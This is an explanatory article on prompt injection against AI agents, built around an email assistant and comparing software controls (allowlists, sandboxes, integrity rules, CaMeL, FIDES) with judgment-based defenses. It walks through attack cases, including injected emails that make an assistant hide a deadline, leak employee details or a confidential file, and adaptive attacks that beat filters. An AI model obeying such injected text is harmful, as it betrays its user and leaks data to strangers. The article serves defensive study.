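# Do software security and social engineering defenses cover each other's gaps in AI agents?

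## Why can an AI agent be attacked both as software and through conversation?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as an email account or a command line. These tools are ordinary programs, with the usual permissions and flaws. The model chooses which tools to use based on text, much of which comes from people its user has never met. An attacker can therefore attack the programs, as with any other software, or write text that misleads the model, as a fraudster misleads an employee.

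### The agent loop

A user might ask an assistant that can read and send their email to summarize the unread messages and forward the summary to the team lead. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent's operation as a loop.

The loop starts when the agent's software gives the model the developer's system prompt and the user's request, both as text. The model then produces a tool call, which is text that names a tool and the values to use with it. Here, the first call fetches unread mail. Code outside the model executes the call and adds the full text of the emails to everything the model has already received. The model runs again on this longer text and produces the next call, which sends a message to the team lead. Some agents also fetch documents from a database before the model runs, or have the model write out its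 reasoning before each call. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another call.

Anyone who knows the user's address can send an email that becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next function call, and that call can send mail. In a plain agent, the code that executes the call checks at most whether the assistant may use the send function. It has no record of whose words led to the call.

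### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the wishes of its principal, the person or organization whose instructions the agent should follow. The name dates from September 2022, when *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) reported an experiment by Riley Goodside. Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage was an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt.

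An attacker who types into the model, as Goodside did, carries out a direct injection. An indirect injection arrives in content that the agent reads while working, without the user's involvement. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, among other systems. The paper listed email assistants among the likely targets and pointed out that an assistant that reads and sends mail could pass a malicious message on to other people's assistants, much as a computer worm spreads.

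An injection can do harm without making the agent send anything. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a fake marketing message in the inbox carries the injection. If the attack succeeds, the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, which still looks normal to the user.

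*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and the AI assistant.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers have dealt with confusion between instructions and data before. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written website builds a query by pasting whatever a visitor typed into the username box into the middle of a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it and delete a whole table. Willison compared this attack to prompt injection in 2022 and named the standard remedy for the SQL attack, the parameterized query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as a value for the gap. The command's structure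 is already fixed, so the visitor's text can't change it.

Language models have no such gap. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent keeps the developer's prompt, the user's request and the returned content in a single context. Markers separate the pieces, but the model processes the markers and everything between them as one sequence. An email that imitates a user's instruction is therefore the same kind of input as a real one.

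*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, while a model only ever predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers can filter out suspected injections, train the model to prioritize real instructions, or label the data as data, but these methods all add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. The NCSC's technical director for platforms research, who signs the article as David C, therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that parameterized queries eliminate SQL injection.

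Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that a 99 percent solution is good enough because no security fix is perfect. Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection completely when used correctly, and a programmer who misuses them can correct the specific mistake. If a model resists 99 out of 100 prompt injections, there is no equivalent line of code to fix for the one that succeeds.

Training has nonetheless greatly reduced the success rates of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that no attacks on its Opus 5 model succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8. This progress is compatible with David C's argument, which concerns guarantees. If the 129 scenarios were independent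 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### The confused deputy

David C recommends that developers stop thinking of prompt injection as a kind of code injection and compare it with the older problem described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). In that paper, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

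No component had malfunctioned. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler running with both the user's authority and its own, with no way to indicate which one a given action relied on. Checking for forbidden file names did not help much, because new sensitive files kept appearing and some requests to write in that directory were legitimate. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies one for the output file. A user with no capability for the billing records can no longer make the compiler write to them.

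The email assistant is in a similar position to the compiler. Its authority to send mail comes from the user, but the recipient and contents of a message may come from a stranger. Hardy's solution needs a program that can specify which authority each action relies on. A compiler's programmers can arrange this because separate pieces of code write the statistics and the debugging output. A language model, however, processes the user's words and the stranger's words in the same calculation, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

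Developers should therefore assume that an attacker might gain the use of any tool the model can call, and should put the limits in deterministic code outside the model. David C also likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it processes. The rule is attractively simple, but such limits can also block legitimate work. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email would lose the right to send mail from the user's account, so it couldn't send the user's summary to the team lead.

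### Two families of defense and what they assume

A software control is a limit that ordinary code enforces from outside the model. Examples are a sandbox, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the computer, and an allowlist of approved email addresses. It works the same way no matter how thoroughly an email has misled the model, but somebody has to be able to list the permitted actions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenses that constrain an agent's actions don't need to recognize an injection, but they do need a clean specification of what the agent should be doing.

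Users often fail to provide one. Ma and colleagues sorted test tasks by how much the request left open, from "change my address to this one" to "do everything on my to-do list", where the list is on a web page. With no defense in place, fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, succeeded in 87.5 percent of cases when the request left the action open, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent in the two groups with more specific requests. In *Understanding prompt injections*, OpenAI likewise warns its customers against instructions as broad as reviewing one's email and taking "whatever action is needed".

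An agent limited to the tools its task requires can still be attacked through those tools. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a defense in which the model chooses the tools for a task before it reads any outside content, and cannot use any others. This protects an assistant asked only to summarize email, because reading mail does not require the send function, but it does not help if the user also wants the summary forwarded. In 17 percent of the test cases, the tools that the task required were also enough for the attack.

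Human-style defenses work by judging a request or checking it with someone. They include skepticism, asking a person for approval, and the callback, which means checking a request with its supposed source over a channel the requester did not supply. They need no list of permitted actions, so in principle they cover situations nobody foresaw. For them to work, a deceptive request must look different from an honest one, or someone who knows the truth must be available.

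Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, give the example of a drive-through worker who hears a customer order a burger and the contents of the cash drawer. The worker does not hand over the money, because people know what is normal in their job and who is asking, pause when something seems off, and can ask the boss. Schneier and Raghavan argue that language models reduce all of this context to text and tend to go ahead where a person would stop and ask. In January 2026 they also called models far more gullible than people, which is less true of the newest models.

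Even with better judgment, an agent could still lack the information it needs to recognize an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that detecting a sophisticated injection amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Suppose the assistant receives an email saying that the team lead has a new address. The message can read the same whether it is true or false, so the assistant can't tell which by scrutinizing the wording.

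### The customer service comparison

OpenAI published that argument in March 2026, after noticing that the most effective injections had begun to resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away access or information. One email from 2025 looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and said the assistant was authorized to submit an employee's details to an outside system. The attack worked in half of the test runs.

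OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for an employer but deals with outsiders, some of whom make threats or falsely claim that a refund never arrived. The employer trains the worker and sets rules but still expects that someone will eventually fool the worker, so other systems cap refunds and flag likely phishing. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human in the same job should have and build the same ones. It describes its own safeguards in ChatGPT in similar terms.

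The comparison to a refund desk holds up well on its main point. Businesses don't expect refund staff to spot every lie, and a cap on refunds works even when a worker is deceived. Both kinds of defense are useful because the cap limits the loss from a successful lie and the worker's judgment reduces the number that succeed.

An agent differs from a human worker in scale because it has copies. A story that fools one worker may not fool the next, but a message that works on one copy of an agent is likely to work on the others. Dziemian and colleagues also found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of their 41 scenarios and to several families of models, although they caution that participants who adapted a successful attack for other models may have inflated the result. If a message deceives one worker into issuing one refund, a limit of $50 per refund holds the loss to $50. If the same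 message works on an agent in 10,000 conversations, the same limit allows a loss of $500,000, unless another control caps the total.

An attacker can also keep trying. A worker who has heard several false stories from the same caller hangs up, whereas an agent may begin each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 1 percent and *k* = 100, this is about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, but in a competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of tailing off. But David C notes that failed tool calls leave traces in the logs, so a company that watches for them may catch an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

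Finally, the agent may have no second channel for verifying a request. A refund worker can call the number on the customer's file or ask a supervisor in person. An assistant whose only tool is a mailbox can do little more than reply, and if an attacker controls the sender's account, the attacker receives the request for confirmation. A developer can give the agent another channel, but has to anticipate the need for one.

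### How researchers measure attacks and defenses

Many of the published numbers come from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace with email, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. Each security test pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask how many appointments there are today, while an injection in the data instructs the agent to send a security code to the attacker. AgentDojo places injections where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, fixed code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see what happened. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in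 Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also runs each attacker's goal by itself, as if the user had asked for it, to see whether the agent could achieve it at all.

The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. Version 1.2.1 has 949 tests, by the count in *SecOPD* (2026), and 560 of them belong to the workspace. AgentDojo reports three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.
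- Attack success rate is the share of security tests in which the attacker achieves the goal.
- Utility under attack is the share of security tests in which the agent completes the user's task despite the injection.

Researchers define the last of these differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a test only if the agent completes the user's task and the attack has no side effects. *SecOPD* counts any completed user task, so an agent that writes the summary and also obeys the attacker adds to both scores.

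A low attack success rate can come from an agent that does very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) recorded no successful attacks on AgentDojo with its usual system prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The transcripts showed that the agent had often put off financial tasks whose details were incomplete, so the researchers switched to a prompt that told it to act without asking for clarification. One of the tests in *Heads of Security* (2026) has the same weakness. An email assistant summarizes messages while an attacker tries to make it write to them, and the test scores only whether the attack succeeds, so an assistant that did nothing would get a perfect score.

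The denominator also varies. AgentDojo divides successes by the number of test pairs, while Dziemian and colleagues divided by the number of attempts. In their study, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Neither kind of rate can be compared with a rate "after 15 attempts" like the one for Opus 5. If each attempt independently had a 0.5 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

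The biggest difference is between fixed attacks, which use the same text against every defense, and adaptive attacks, which take account of the defense they face, as a determined attacker would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks with a large computing budget had success rates above 90 percent against most of the 12.

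Attackers with fewer resources succeed less often, but still much more often than tests with fixed attacks indicate. The attacker in Ma and colleagues' experiments has no inside knowledge of the defense and learns only whether an attempt worked. PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text for injections, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attack succeeded 28 percent of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, the success rate rose from zero to only 4.6 percent, so the choice of model matters as well as the defense. The filter also cut benign utility by between a quarter and a half on every model, because it removed harmless content that the agent needed. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time with no defense, so a near-zero score on that model is almost no evidence that the defense works.

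## What would it mean for two defenses to cover each other's gaps?

Security engineers usually combine several defenses, a strategy called defense in depth, and expect each one to catch some of what the others miss. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, applies this idea to agents and says that each layer "provides residual coverage for gaps in other layers". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that very high safety usually requires several layers because no single technique is dependable enough. The layers are often pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. An accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up, so how much the stack helps depends on where the holes are.

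The expectation that two defenses cover each other's gaps combines three claims that need separate evidence. The weakest is that each defense stops some attacks that the other misses. A stronger claim is that their failures are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one defense is no more likely than any other attack to get past the second. The third is that both defenses still work when they run together.

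The email assistant illustrates the weakest claim. An allowlist of approved addresses stops it from sending a summary to a stranger, however convincing the stranger's email was. The allowlist would let the assistant send a false payment instruction to a colleague, but the assistant's skepticism may prevent that. Each defense is therefore worth having, whether or not their failures are independent.

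Defenses that work well alone can interfere with each other when combined. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes stacks in which one defense rewords text to break up hidden instructions, but a later defense needs the original wording to judge whether an action is legitimate. The later defense then rejects actions it should allow. One stack in the paper stopped every attack in a fixed set but let the agent complete only 5 percent of its ordinary tasks.

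Two defenses compose when together they stop attacks that either alone would miss, and neither weakens the other or stops legitimate work. How much a second defense adds depends partly on how independent it is of the first, though this definition does not require independence.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose one layer misses 10 percent of attacks and another misses 5 percent. If their failures are independent, 0.5 percent of attacks (10 percent of 5 percent) get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to multiply the miss rates of all the layers, and states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

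Multiplication gives the wrong answer if the failures are correlated. For two layers with miss rates *a* and *b* and a correlation of *ρ* between their failures, the share of attacks that both miss is exactly

*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

To see why, we can record a 1 for each attack that a layer misses and a 0 for each attack that it stops. The averages of the two layers' records, *a* and *b*, are their miss rates. For each attack, the product of the two values is 1 only when both layers miss, so the average product is the share of attacks that both layers miss. This share equals *ab* plus the covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, √(*a*(1 − *a*)) and √(*b*(1 − *b*)). *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety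 rules.

With miss rates of 10 and 5 percent, the possible results range from zero to 5 percent:

| How the failures relate | Correlation | Missed by both layers | Out of 10,000 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack passes both layers | −0.08 | 0% | 0 |
| Failures are independent | 0 | 0.5% | 50 |
| Failures are moderately correlated | 0.3 | about 2.5% | about 250 |
| Every attack that the stronger layer misses also passes the weaker | 0.69 | 5% | 500 |

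The correlation cannot reach 1 here, because both layers would have to miss exactly the same attacks, and one misses twice as many as the other. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives a formula for the maximum, which is about 0.69 for these rates. At that maximum, the weaker layer stops none of the attacks that the stronger layer misses. At a correlation of 0.3 it stops half of them, and if the failures were independent it would stop nine tenths.

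Failures can be correlated even if the layers have no flaw in common, because some attacks are harder for both layers to stop. Suppose nine attacks in ten are crude and one is skillful. The first layer misses 5 percent of the crude attacks and 55 percent of the skillful ones, or 10 percent overall. The second misses 1 percent and 41 percent, or 5 percent overall. Even if the failures are independent within each group, about 2.3 percent of all attacks get past both layers, more than four times the 0.5 percent expected from multiplying the overall rates.

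Software engineers ran into this problem when they had separate teams write versions of the same program to make it more reliable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that such versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same hard parts. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) conclude that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct", although systems built from several versions were still much more reliable on average than single versions.

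Littlewood and Strigini also point out that two layers work better than independent ones if each succeeds wherever the other fails, as in the first row of the table. They recommend making each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

A software control and a model's judgment look like a promising pair by this standard, since persuasive wording has no effect on an allowlist. Yang found some support for this on a fixed collection of agent actions, where a set of rules and a language-model judge failed almost independently while pairs of judges tended to fail together. But defenses that use different methods don't necessarily fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven jailbreak safeguards, several of which worked in quite different ways, and concluded that their failures were not independent.

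Adding layers can also block more legitimate work, because a legitimate action, like an attack, has to pass every layer. If two layers each independently block 5 percent of legitimate actions by mistake, together they block almost 10 percent. Correlation helps here, because if both layers wrongly block the same actions, the total stays at 5 percent.

### What an adaptive attacker changes

A miss rate is an average over a particular set of attacks, and a real attacker can choose different ones. In the example with crude and skillful attacks, an attacker who sends only skillful ones gets about 23 percent of them past both layers, ten times the average for the mix.

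An attacker who finds one message that works can also reuse it. With independent failures, 50 of the 10,000 attacks in the table pass both layers. If the agent responds consistently, any of those 50 will work almost every time. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders may exploit a security hole intensively until somebody fixes it. For the same reason, Yang warns that nearly independent failures on a fixed collection of cases offer no assurance against an attack aimed at the cases both layers miss.

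The weakest joint case therefore matters more than the average against a determined attacker. A defender needs to know whether any attack passes both layers, how hard one is to find, and how much damage it can do. The average is still useful for estimating the risk from attackers who send the same material to everybody. It also gives a rough idea of how many attempts blind guessing takes. An attacker with a 0.5 percent chance per attempt needs 200 attempts on average, compared with 20 at 5 percent. An attacker who learns from each failure will usually need fewer.

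Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three experiments that researchers can easily confuse:

- Attack each defense separately, with prompts designed to beat that defense. This shows which harmful goals an attacker can reach past each one.
- Run the same prompts through both defenses. The correlation formula applies to this experiment.
- Attack the assembled stack with knowledge of everything in it. This is the situation that a deployed system faces.

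Testing two defenses separately does not show how well they work together. An attacker could beat an automated filter and a careful reader separately but still struggle to beat both with one message, because a message that gets past the filter may look absurd to the reader, and one that convinces the reader may trigger the filter. Defenses that each stop an attack on their own can also fail when they run in sequence, because the first may change or remove something that the second needs.

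### Three kinds of failure

Miss rates do not show why an attack got through, and the fix depends on the reason. For example, the email assistant might have an allowlist for outgoing mail and instructions to question unusual requests.

In a single-layer failure, one defense fails at its own job. For example, an email convinces the assistant that the team lead has a new address, and the assistant tries to send the summary there. The address is not on the allowlist, so the message is blocked. Layering works well against this kind of failure, and better judgment by the assistant would make it rarer.

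Some attacks fall outside what either layer is designed to stop. For example, an email might convince the assistant that a supplier's invoice is a duplicate, so the assistant archives it. The allowlist has no effect because archiving sends no mail, and the assistant doesn't question the request because tidying an inbox is routine. The user needs another defense, such as a rule that the assistant may not archive invoices.

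An interface failure is an attack that succeeds even though each defense works as designed, because one defense relies on something the other does not guarantee. Suppose the company's mail system labels messages from company accounts as internal, and the assistant questions unusual requests only when they come from outside. An attacker takes over an intern's account and asks for a confidential file. The mail system correctly labels the message as internal, so the assistant follows its rule and sends the file without questioning the request. The attack works because the assistant treats the label as proof that a colleague wrote the message, when the mail system checked only which account sent it.

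In this last example, the label makes the assistant less careful than it would be without one, so the two defenses do not cover each other's gaps. Testing each defense separately would not reveal the problem, because both would pass. Adding a third defense that relied on the same label would not help. The company has to change what the assistant assumes or what the mail system checks.

### Secure components that fail when joined

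Computer scientists studied such problems long before language models existed. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, examined systems that handle both secret and ordinary information. In these systems, users with low clearance must learn nothing about what users with high clearance do. Under one formulation, anything a low-clearance user sees must remain possible no matter what high-clearance users have entered.

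*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains McCullough's example of two components that each meet this requirement. Each component gives one secret answer to every secret request. If it receives a cancel command when no request is waiting, it may or may not tell low-clearance users that there was nothing to cancel. A low-clearance user learns nothing from the message, because there may have been no requests or the component may have answered them all. The user also learns nothing from silence, because the component can stay silent whether or not a request is waiting.

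McCullough then connected the components so that each one's answers became the other's requests. A single secret request circulates indefinitely and is always waiting at one of the two components, so they can never both report that there was nothing to cancel. A low-clearance user who sees both components report nothing to cancel therefore knows that there has been no secret activity.

McLean also calculated how much information the connection could leak. If the components work fast enough, neither leaks anything alone, and half the time each reports that there was nothing to cancel. Once they are connected, both reports appear together a quarter of the time when the secret side is silent and never when it is active. A hostile program on the secret side could use this difference to leak about a sixth of a bit per observation.

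McLean concluded that "feedback is the culprit" when secure components lose their security in combination. Components that run side by side stay secure, and components in a one-way chain mostly do. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that this kind of security survives composition without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it even with feedback. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, instead described a property called restrictiveness, which a system has if all its components have it.

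An agent contains feedback, because the result of each tool call returns to the model and influences the next call. These theorems do not apply to it directly, since they require an exact description of each component's behavior, which nobody has for a language model. But they suggest that designers should look closely at places where the output of one defense becomes the input of another. For example, when a permission check blocks an action, the model reads the error message and may use it to choose its next attempt.

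Email offers a more recent case, and one that directly affects an assistant that judges messages partly by their sender. An email can name its sender in several places. The sending server supplies an address that readers usually don't see, and the message carries a separate "From" address that they do. Receiving servers commonly run three checks:

- SPF checks whether the sending server may send mail for the domain in the hidden address.
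- DKIM verifies a digital signature and the domain that signed it.
- DMARC checks whether the domain in the visible address matches one that SPF or DKIM has verified.

Together, these checks should prevent anyone from forging the visible sender address. *Composition Kills* (Chen, Paxson and Jiang, 2020) found that the checks were sometimes applied to different senders. SPF could verify one identity while DMARC applied the result to another, so a forged message passed. In other cases the server checked one address and the mail program displayed a different one. All ten email providers and 19 mail programs tested were vulnerable to at least some of the 18 types of exploit the researchers found.

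These failures occurred largely at the interfaces between components. One of the researchers told Dark Reading in *Email security features fail to prevent phishable from addresses* that the components "followed the spec", but in a different way than others may have expected. The visible sender is trustworthy only if every check concerns the same identity and the mail program displays that identity, which no component can ensure by itself.

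### People and agents as parts of a protocol

Even if all the email checks agree, somebody still has to read the message and decide what to do. In 2007, Carl Ellison proposed including that person in the security analysis. A network protocol specifies the messages that computers exchange. Ellison's "ceremony" extends it to include people as nodes, with their own memory and ways of processing information. What they see on a screen or say on the phone counts as communication within the system. According to the abstract, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007), a secure ceremony withstands social engineering as well as ordinary attacks, and some secure protocols "imply ceremonies that cannot be made secure". For example, a protocol might be secure only if a busy person compares two long strings of digits correctly every time.

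Ceremony analysis turns assumptions about people into steps that a designer has to examine. A protocol designer might write "the user confirms the new address with the team lead by phone" and leave the call itself out of the analysis. In a ceremony, the designer also has to specify where the user gets the phone number and what happens if nobody answers. If the number comes from the suspicious email, the user may confirm the address with the attacker.

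Ellison thought the main remaining work was to model how people remember and process information, and wanted experimental psychologists or cognitive scientists to do it. An agent is also a hard node to model. It exchanges structured messages with tools, as a computer does, but it also acts on persuasive prose, as a person does. Its memory is mostly the text in its context, some of which outsiders may have written. Researchers can test an agent thousands of times under the same conditions, which they can't do with a person, but a new version of the model may behave differently.

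## What do software controls still guarantee once an agent has been deceived?

Nobody can predict how a language model will respond to every message, so designers of strict software controls assume that an attack has already worked. They suppose, for example, that an email has deceived the model and that the model now produces whatever tool calls the attacker wants. Any remaining protection has to come from the code between the model and its tools.

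Software controls can still stop a deceived agent from taking specific actions, such as sending mail outside the company. They can't ensure that the agent's summaries are accurate, because ordinary code can't tell an accurate summary from a misleading one.

### Sandboxes and least privilege

A sandbox limits what a program can reach. A coding agent might run in one that contains a copy of a single project and has no network connection. If an attacker deceives the agent, it may ruin the copy, but it can't read the user's other files or send the project to anyone. The operating system enforces these limits without any information about the agent's task. They hold only if the sandbox has no exploitable flaw, and agents are now skilled at finding software flaws.

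The email assistant benefits less from a sandbox because it needs access to an outside mail server. Once it has that access, the sandbox doesn't distinguish between sending a summary to the team lead and sending a confidential file to a stranger. Separating the two requires a finer control that examines individual tool calls.

Two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) apply to such a control. The first is least privilege, which means that a program should have only the privileges it needs for its job. The assistant needs to read unread mail and send one message to the team lead, so it shouldn't be able to delete mail or write to anyone else. The second is complete mediation, which *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The assistant's tenth message needs the same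 check as its first, and no route to the mail server can bypass that check.

Even a simple allowlist of tools is dependable within its scope. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test in which each role had its own list of permitted tools, and the system blocked all 151 requests for tools outside the list. However, nearly half of the 206 prompt injection requests succeeded, and all the successful ones were for permitted tools.

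A tighter list would stop more attacks, but it is harder to write for an agent than for a phone app, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs and others can check them against its code. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the privileges it needs depend on the request. If a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, least privilege means access to that page and its comment box and nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different privileges. The system could clear everything the agent has read and start again, which is safe but loses useful context. Otherwise, it has to work out the new privileges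 while a stranger's text is still in the context.

The check also has to happen at a level where rules can distinguish actions by what they do. Many browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes, and restricting where on the screen an agent may click does little to restrict what the click will do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a sandbox called ceLLMate that checks the messages the browser sends to websites instead. A request to post a comment looks different from a request to delete a project, whatever the agent clicked.

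### Biba's integrity rules and the reference monitor

An allowlist treats a call the same way whether the user or a stranger suggested it. An older set of rules, which Biba developed for military computers in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), takes the source into account. These rules rank programs and data by integrity, meaning how much one can rely on them.

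*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies two of the rules to agents. A program that reads data below its level drops to the level of that data, and a program may not write to anything above its level. The email assistant starts at a high level because it has read only the user's request. When it opens a stranger's email, it drops to a low level. Sending mail from the user's account counts as a high-level action, so the system then blocks it. Both rules are needed because the first records that the stranger may have influenced the assistant, and the second prevents that influence from having consequences.

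Windows Vista used a similar idea when it ran Internet Explorer at a low integrity level, so that an attacker who took over the browser still couldn't change system files. Biba's rules have the same drawback as the privilege-dropping rule that David C likes. The email assistant can't forward the summary after reading the mail.

Rules of this kind need a component to enforce them. In 1972 Anderson called this component a reference monitor and gave three requirements for it, which Narisetty and colleagues use as a checklist for agents. The monitor must check every access, the program it checks must not be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works. For an agent, the monitor is code that receives each proposed tool call, compares the tool's name and arguments with a policy, and either runs the call or refuses it. A language model can't serve as the monitor,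 because nobody can verify that it will apply the policy to every input.

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent are three published designs with such a monitor. They differ mainly in what the monitor knows about a call.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and others introduced CaMeL in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the paper's example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker may have added text to the notes.

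A plain agent would choose its next action after reading the notes, so the text added to them could lead it to do anything its tools allow. In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads outside text and puts its answers into variables. The privileged model refers to these variables by name, but never sees their contents or any outside text.

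This division prevents the attacker from adding steps to the plan, but it doesn't protect the values used in the plan. Text in the notes could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address in place of Bob's. The privileged model would then carry out the right plan and send the document to the wrong person. CaMeL adds a check for this:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, which finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
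2. A special interpreter runs the program one step at a time. It attaches tags to each value that record where the value came from and who may read it.
3. For the two extractions, the interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the extracted address as coming from the notes, because it tracks which values were used to produce which others.
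5. Before it sends the document, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might allow a message only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unfamiliar, the system can ask the user.

CaMeL's tags record where data came from. They are called capabilities, but unlike the capabilities in Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem, they don't carry the right to use a file. *ToolFence* (2026) points out that they are labels on data and that the interpreter does the enforcing.

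Text in the notes therefore can't make the agent delete files or email a stranger, even if it completely controls the quarantined model. It could still make that model return the name of the wrong document. If Bob is allowed to read that document, the check passes and he receives it.

Narisetty and colleagues report that no attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded within the range of threats CaMeL was built for. Compared with an undefended agent, CaMeL completed fewer tasks (77 percent rather than 84 percent) and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. Developers have to rebuild an agent to use it, and users have to write and maintain the policies. Willison is nervous about relying on users for this because he still finds it hard to set permissions for cloud services after two decades of work on application security.

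The creators also showed that attackers can leak information in ways the tags don't track. In one, the attacker sets up an error that occurs only if the private data meets some condition, and can learn something about that data from whether the program stops.

### FIDES

Some tasks don't fit a plan written in advance. If the user says "do everything on my to-do list", the privileged model can't write the program until it knows what is on the list. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that keeps the ordinary agent loop and lets the model choose each step after seeing some of the earlier results.

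FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label says whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both:

{Ann, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

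Before each tool call, ordinary code applies a policy to the labels. For an action with serious consequences, the policy may require that only trusted data influenced the decision. For a message, it may require that every recipient is on the list of permitted readers for its contents.

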